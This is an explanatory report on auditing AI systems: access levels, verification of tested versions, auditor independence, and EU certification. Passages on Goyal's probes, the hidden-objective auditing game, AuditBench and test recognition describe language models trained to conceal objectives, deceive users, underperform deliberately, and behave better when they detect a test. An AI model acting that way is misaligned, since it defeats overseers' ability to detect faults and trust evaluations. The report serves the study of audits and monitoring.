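In one study of fairness audits, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which stood for group membership. The training rewarded a gap between the two groups' average predictions in some classifiers and penalised it in others, so the true gaps varied widely. A probe estimated each gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to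 0.03.

An auditor can estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups by sending n queries, half for each group. If the predictions within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a standard error of 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.3, 100 queries give a standard error of 0.06, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 3,600 queries. Seeing the hidden layers doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.

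Goyal and colleagues then simulated a provider that cheats. When the auditor asks about one case, the provider returns the system's answer to another. In a hiring audit, the provider might answer a query about a rejected woman with the result for a similar applicant whom the tool accepted. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and made the cheating hard to spot by substituting the closest case that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

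A probe given only the predictions could not distinguish real answers from substituted ones. Its area under the curve, the measure used in the sepsis study, stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A yes or no alone does not show which case produced it. Access to the raw score raised the area by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Together these brought the area to roughly 0.7, which is far from proof of cheating in any single case. More queries helped only up to about 100 per classifier.

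In the simulation, the provider handed over the real internals of the substituted case. A provider more determined to cheat might forge those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers would be harder than faking a single answer.

For the audit of lying, they used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In the recorded exchanges, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average areas under the curve:

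| What the probe could see | 100 exchanges | 3,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer with 100 exchanges was slightly better than 3,000 exchanges without that layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule that suited one model could be too lax for another.

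The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one kind, a model denied knowing something after the user stated a harmful intention, and in another, it changed its answer under pressure. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On answers changed under pressure, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made this slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues plausibly suggest that the probes had partly learned to spot the instruction to deceive. An auditor with such a detector could truthfully report 99% on the kinds of lie it was trained on and still miss most of the lies that matter.

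These results have limits. The classifiers in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny and their data artificial. The language models were real, but the exchanges came from a benchmark and covered only one audit question. The auditors were simulated, so they couldn't follow a hunch, read an email or interview an engineer, and they learned from examples labelled with the correct answers, which real auditors seldom have. For every combination, the maps show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which is better than an auditor should expect. Access stopped at the hidden layers, so the study doesn't show how much access to weights, training data or documents would help.

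The fairness result is still the easiest to trust, because the arithmetic would be the same for a large system. It suggests that if a provider refuses to open its hiring model, an auditor can ask for many more queries instead and lose little. Extra queries would not help with substituted answers.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Human auditors can pursue leads that a small network can't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only query the model failed, while teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

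This directly supports Casper and colleagues' position, but there was only one black-box team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a similar game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

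Their own experiment suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained 56 versions of a Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct.

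With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format, from many openings written by a second AI model. This is a black-box method, since the agent saw only outputs. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3% overall. The model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed false leads.

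The agent sometimes had the right clue but failed to use it. For example, one model tended to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool for reading activations pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Experienced people, or a stronger AI agent, might have learned more from the same tools.

The experiment also provides only limited support for public testing. The black-box tools that succeeded require control over the exact text the model receives, which users of a public chatbot don't normally have. On the hardest models, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%, and none beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who found nothing in one of those models would have learned very little, with or without access to its internals.

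### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Providers have good reason to be cautious about trade secrets. Word probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and design, as Charnock and colleagues note, and activations and gradients may let someone reconstruct parts of it. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes this worry at Anthropic and OpenAI. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators inside one company from working inside another at the same time. An observer might protect secrets but also discourage staff from speaking openly.

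In response to the fear of leaks, Casper and colleagues argue that developers already accept a greater risk, because they regularly recruit researchers from one another. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle another problem Reuters reports: the information a company most wants to protect may be the information an auditor needs to judge a risk. A secure room lets the auditor see this information, but the two sides can still disagree about what the auditor may publish.

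Training data and logs may contain medical records, job applications or private conversations, so giving an auditor access to them also raises privacy concerns. Often the auditor needs only totals. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor receives a mock model and mock data, writes tests on those, and submits the tests to run on the real ones. A hospital could run an auditor's tests on its triage logs this way and return only counts. But counts for very small groups can still identify a patient, and the auditor has to trust that the hospital ran the tests unchanged.

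The security objection is the one supported by recent incidents. An auditor who can switch off a model's filters has a more dangerous product than any customer has, and a malicious auditor could use it to plan a cyberattack. The test itself can also cause harm. OpenAI has described incidents during outside cybersecurity tests of its models. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In another, the testing company Irregular had intended to isolate its tests from the internet, but a set-up mistake gave the models access to it. Confidentiality agreements would not have prevented either incident, so the auditor's test environment needs checking before the test begins.

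Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities and get around its safeguards, so refusing auditors deeper access doesn't remove these risks.

Several methods offer more access without handing the model over:

| Method | How it works | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| On-site room | The auditor works at the provider's premises, on machines the provider controls | In use at AI companies, and routine in nuclear inspection |
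| Secure interface | The auditor sends analyses to the provider's servers and gets results back, while the weights stay there | Partly in use: some providers sell fine-tuning this way, but interfaces for full white-box work are still a research problem |
| Sealed computing environment | Protected hardware runs the auditor's test on the provider's model, and neither side sees the other's material | Not yet reliable at scale, partly because all parties must be online at once |
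| Cryptographic proof | The provider proves that a stated computation took place, without revealing the model or data (a "zero-knowledge" proof) | Mainly research, since large computations are still too demanding |

The judgements on sealed environments and cryptographic proofs come from a January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues. Both methods would be most valuable where neither side trusts the other. For now, on-site work is the most developed way to give an auditor deep access. It works well with older safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of every file the auditor opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team. They also suggest having an AI system summarise what no auditor may see, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

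OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced on-site work by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use.

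Working on site doesn't guarantee much access, however. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the disagreement partly because Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

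### Whether the tested system is the one people use

Even a careful auditor may test a different system from the one customers use, sometimes without any deceit by the provider. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day pre-release evaluation that the auditor's version no longer matches the one on sale. After release, a provider may send some customers' requests to a cheaper model. It may also prepare a special version for the auditor, as Volkswagen in effect did for emissions tests.

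The auditor should begin by recording what the test covered. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its access to tools and the test set-up among the things that assessments need to disclose. A version number is weak evidence of which system was tested, because a provider can change the system without changing the number. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, is better because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the hash of the weights and settings in the test matches the hash on the servers that customers use, the files are the same. The auditor has to see the hash calculated on both machines, because otherwise the provider could report the same code twice.

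An auditor without access to the servers can open an ordinary customer account that the provider can't connect with the audit, then send the same requests through that account and through the access provided for the audit. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to compare patterns over many requests, such as how often each route refuses. If a different model handles 1% of requests, the auditor needs to send about 300 for a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from it, and would still have to recognise that answer as different.

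This comparison is also a defence against the substituted answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. A probe that uses one prediction can't detect the substitution, but an auditor who sends the same case through a customer account may get the true answer and notice the conflict. The comparison works only for products that anyone can buy, so it can't be used on a bank's internal credit model.

An auditor can use the hospital's logs to check a system like the triage tool more directly, because the tool should give the same answer each time it receives the same data. The auditor takes a few thousand real cases from the logs, runs them through the version the provider supplied for the audit, and compares the results with what the tool proposed at the time. Any mismatch needs an explanation. The test is strong because the hospital holds the logs and the provider can't easily alter them, but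 the hospital must also have recorded which version was running.

The auditor may ask the provider for a signed statement about facts that these checks cannot establish. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that the findings of one evaluation did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is easy to make and depends on the provider's honesty, but it gives the auditor a specific claim to hold the company to if it turns out to be false.

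A match on the day of the test may also no longer hold a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its stated assumptions fails. For the triage tool, one assumption might be that the hash stays the same. The old finding would have lapsed the day the March update was released, without anyone having to decide whether the change was important.

### When a model recognises a test

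Even when auditors test the right system, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use, because the most capable language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that finding no failures in black-box testing is therefore no longer strong evidence that a model is safe.

The more often misbehaving models detect a test and behave well during it, the less a pass tells the auditor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and has a test that catches 90% of misbehaving models and never flags a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the chance that it misbehaves falls to about 1%. But if half of the misbehaving models detect the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass leaves a chance of about 6%. If all of them detect it, a pass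 leaves the chance unchanged at 10%. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because a model that detects one will probably detect the others.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, an audit that finds no fault is much less reliable, but a failure is still good evidence of a problem.

The possibility that a model can recognise tests also strengthens the case for deeper access. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes examining a model's activations to see whether it internally distinguishes tests from real use. A positive result would lower confidence in the tests but would not show that the model misbehaves, because it might register the difference without acting on it. Records of ordinary use are a simpler remedy where an auditor can get them, because they show how the model behaves when it is not being tested.

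## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with deep access may find a fault and still leave it out of the report, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts on it. Whether this happens depends partly on the auditor's honesty and partly on who can reward or punish the auditor for the result. A provider can influence an auditing firm without owning it.

### Five sources of influence

If the provider of the triage tool hires a firm to audit it, the provider chooses the firm, perhaps because the firm's earlier reports were lenient, and pays it. The provider may also set the scope, for example by asking about average accuracy but not about accuracy for patients over seventy. The contract may let the provider edit the report or keep it secret. The firm may also hope to be hired for next year's audit, or for consulting work that pays better than auditing.

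A rule against one source of dependence leaves the others in place. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but add that an auditor on a flat fee may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing audits of AI, makes a similar point about consulting. It cites research showing that financial auditors tended to do worse audits when clients had said they might buy other services later.

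Outside auditors examined the product of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, in what they called a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped to frame the questions. The auditors belonged to a different organisation, but *Outsider Oversight* concludes that the arrangement compromised their independence. The objection is fair, though a company's engineers often know best where their system is weak. An auditor can take their suggestions and remain independent if it can also ask questions the company dislikes, and if the report identifies who proposed each question.

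An auditor is also less independent if the company can block its report. Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's review of its risk report, but people who read only published reviews can't tell how many others a company has blocked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

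The old system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

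The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers picked half of them at random for a new system, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Each had a 20% chance of a repeat.
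4. From the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, as judged by the repeat measurements.

A 20% chance that the agency will repeat a reading is enough to make habitual lying risky for an auditor. If an auditor files ten false readings and the agency picks readings independently, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A single mismatch might reflect ordinary variation in the plant's emissions, but a run of mismatches in the same direction would be hard to attribute to that variation.

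The agency also repeated measurements at a random sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. For particulates, 59% of plants broke the limit, but standard audits reported violations at only 7%, according to the news article *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

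Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them. This may be the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that the dishonesty came mainly from how the audits were arranged, and that a regulator that only screened out bad firms would have missed much of the problem.

The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. The research network J-PAL puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had routinely ignored violations.

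Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that payment and the prospect of future work are problems in themselves, though the agencies weren't assigned at random.

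In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can choose who audits which plant.

How well this would work for AI depends on the audit. A factory's emissions have a numerical limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney two weeks later. A narrow test of a triage tool is similar, since a second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's cases from the same hospital logs. But if an auditor must judge whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, a second honest auditor might well disagree, and a bonus for agreement would reward guessing the other's opinion.

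Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised organisations that assess the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of these organisations specialise in one danger, such as deception or biological weapons, so a random draw would often select an auditor with the wrong expertise. Random assignment seems better suited to hiring tools and medical software, where the tests are simpler and more firms could learn to run them.

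### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer selects and pays the auditor.

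The city's rules specify which ratios to report for sex and race. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither may still be complying, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Each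 employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but a missing report may mean the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't cover it, or is breaking the law.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

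An employer may have good reason to withhold an unfavourable audit. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, while publishing a low impact ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination. Employers decided which reports to publish, so the public record could be too favourable even if every auditor in New York was honest. The data can't prove that employers withheld unfavourable audits, but that explanation fits both the interviews and the numbers.

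For a later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the bias audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved copies.

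Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90. It also selects 30 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If those 200 were 100 men, of whom it selected 25, and 100 women, of whom it selected 5, the true rates are 125/600 for men and 95/600 for women, and the ratio falls to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once the missing data is counted.

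The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main figures. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to make one, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

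The city agency didn't depend on the employers for money, so commercial pressure can't explain why it missed so much. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A checker needs skill and a procedure as well as independence. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

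### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users to undergo a yearly independent audit, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they handle the risks from their recommendation algorithms. These duties already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules.

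The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but Article 37 of the Digital Services Act restricts the relationship. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. No auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. The platform must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

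| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | New York hiring tools | Large platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The employer | The platform |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The employer | The platform |
| Who sets the scope | The state, through a standard format | The state, through a standard format | The city for the ratios, the auditor for much of the rest | The Act, which lists the duties to check |
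| What happens to the report | Goes to the plant and the regulator | Goes to the plant and the regulator | The employer posts a summary | The platform publishes it, minus confidential parts |
| Future work | At most three years in a row | Assigned by others, with pay tied to accuracy from year two | The employer can rehire the auditor | At most ten years in a row |

The platform rules are stricter than New York's, and a platform can't privately exempt itself, because the Commission designates which platforms they cover. But platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system, which also limited repeat work and still produced false reports. A large accounting firm may have more reputation to lose than a small testing firm in Gujarat, but unless someone else repeats the measurements, readers can't tell how often the platforms' auditors are wrong.

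An auditor may subcontract work to specialists on algorithms or fundamental rights, who may have conflicts of interest even if the lead firm has none. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that lead auditors struggle to supervise subcontractors even in financial auditing, where they understand the work. Few accountants would notice if a subcontractor chose an easy test for a recommendation algorithm.

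### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how far an auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI developer state one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The levels describe the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, not the company's safety, so an audit at a high level could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards are poor.

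| Level | Typical work | What it can miss | Independence required | When feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, mostly through queries | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts | Now, with early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to internals | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training | Waiting periods before changing sides, and no heavy dependence on one client | Early to mid-2026 |
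| 3, high | Several years of white-box access and constant monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Someone other than the company pays | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the hardware, and surprise inspections | Wholly new ways to cheat | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involved | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Only level 1 had been tried when they wrote. They offer no test of whether audits at higher levels find more faults, and many of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits.

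A weakness of the scheme is that it changes who pays only at level 3, which doesn't exist yet. In Gujarat, payment by the client coincided with false reports even in simple, cheap audits of a single plant. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but they don't pick one because the evidence is thin. A regulator could manage a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Insurers could also hire the auditors, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, and many people harmed by an AI system will never have a claim.

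### When the auditor is also an AI system

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to do part of the checking, which creates a kind of dependence that contracts don't reveal. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, propose grading an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Principal independence** concerns who controls and pays the auditor.
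- **Substrate independence** concerns whether the auditor's AI shares a model family, tools or filters with the system under audit.
- **Evidence independence** concerns whether the provider or others could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the auditor but the auditor uses the same model as the provider and relies on the system's own account of what it did, the audit gets 0.

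The second scale is based on the chance that the audited system and the auditor's AI both miss the same fault. If each misses a given kind of fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, that chance is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.10, it is 1% if there is no correlation and about 5% if ρ = 0.44. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, because n of them are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors, or about two when n = 9 and ρ = 0.44. The value 0.44 comes from an earlier study in which nine AI judges from seven model families graded text, not companies.

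Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculated how often different audits would find and report a fault that the audited agent had missed. In their model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at catching. An internal team with a different model and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%. So a company that hires an outside firm could get a worse audit than its own staff would have done.

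These percentages follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real agents. One assumption is that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, which seems high for a team whose boss wants to launch the product. The paper also shows that the overall grade, which is the lowest of the three grades, can mislead. The internal team gets a 1 overall because of its reporting line, yet in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on every scale, which scores 45.8%. The three separate grades are therefore more informative. A planned test of the protocol with planted faults would show whether the scales predict anything.

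### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation gives auditors the deepest access, but it may also be the hardest arrangement to keep independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defines it as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Someone who spends months at the provider can catch problems earlier than a test just before release could, learn whom to ask, and notice when daily practice departs from written policy.

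The months an evaluator spends embedded in a company may also weaken its judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers submit to evaluation voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over this one. An embedded evaluator has more to lose than an outside tester, because almost everything it knows depends on the company's continued permission.

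The Gujarat result partly eases the worry about closeness. The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant couldn't dismiss them, so familiarity may do less damage if the company can't end the arrangement. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant and had little chance to make friends there, so the experiment didn't test the effect of spending six months alongside a company's staff.

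One remedy is to rotate evaluators and impose a cooling-off period before they can take a job at the company. But an evaluator who leaves takes knowledge that a successor needs months to rebuild, and AI companies already worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors. There are few experts, and many hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that its recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

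Rotating auditors looks weak on its own, since Gujarat's old system already did it. A guaranteed right to publish, including the right to say what the company refused to show, would more directly address the risk that a company buries bad news. But it would not protect an evaluator from losing access the following year. That would require someone other than the company to decide which evaluators return.

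The AI Office has not settled these questions. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 and has asked for proposals on how long evaluators should stay, what they should see, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report. Rotation and cooling-off periods are also possible topics.

### Who checks the auditors

In July 2026, the AI Office presented a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says that evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

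The scores would apply to evaluators that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models engage under the voluntary Code of Practice, so they wouldn't cover the auditor of a hiring tool. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) from June made clear that the July workshop was not about the experts the Commission may itself appoint.

If the AI Office adds together an evaluator's marks on each criterion, an excellent evaluator that earns 80% of its income from one developer could score as well as a competent one with no ties. Requiring a minimum mark on each criterion would prevent this, though a strict minimum might leave too few evaluators. A think tank called interface has proposed a clear accreditation scheme run by the AI Office, and would exempt a provider from outside assessment only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This narrow exemption would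 give new evaluators a reason to enter the market, but four weeks is short, and a provider could deliberately search badly to get the exemption.

For other AI systems, the nearest thing to a common standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, which are companies' internal procedures for handling AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it regulates the certifier's impartiality but doesn't address whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the client's, or whether the client could have altered its records. A certificate for good procedures also doesn't establish that a particular triage tool ranks patients correctly.

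Accreditation keeps out unqualified auditors, but it wasn't enough in Gujarat. The auditors there were certified, and their reports changed because of a set of reforms that included having someone repeat their measurements. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American board that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. It could inspect finished audits and withdraw accreditation. To work as the checks did in Gujarat, it would have to redo some of the tests as well as read the paperwork.

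### State auditors and private ones

A public auditor doesn't depend on the provider for business, and the law can give it access that a private firm has to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, for example, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or the Commission, rather than the provider, may appoint independent experts to do so.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer a mixture of public and private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff and speed. Some governments have invested heavily. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20 people. But New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that an agency may fail at a technical task if it lacks the means or habits to do it. Gujarat introduced private audits because its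 High Court thought that state inspections had failed.

State auditors can also have conflicts of interest. A government may want its country's leading AI company to succeed, or may use the system under audit. *Null Compliance* cites research that found official air quality measurements were biased where local politicians had a say in where the monitors went, even though no company was paying for the measurements.

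Under the Gujarat reform, private firms took the measurements, but others assigned the auditors, paid them and checked their work. Something similar could work for the triage tool. A health regulator could draw an auditor from an approved list, pay it from a levy on providers, and have a second team rerun a sample of the cases. The provider would still bear the cost, but it could no longer replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

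## Notified bodies: certification and later changes to a system

Some high-risk AI systems will need a certificate from a notified body before their providers can sell them in the EU. Notified bodies are outside organisations, usually private firms, that a national authority has designated to issue these certificates. The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, as Gujarat's factories once did with their auditors. But a notified body can refuse the certificate, or later suspend or withdraw it.

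The certification requirement takes effect with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. General-purpose models don't need this certificate, and the Commission already supervises them directly.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly rewrote, sets a procedure for each type of high-risk system.

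| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| The other seven listed areas, including recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider alone |
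| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

The biometric systems on the list identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. The official standards, called "harmonised standards", are technical rules that create a legal presumption of compliance for anyone who follows them, but their preparation has run late. Until they or equivalent specifications from the Commission exist, every high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. The market surveillance authority takes that role for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

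Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

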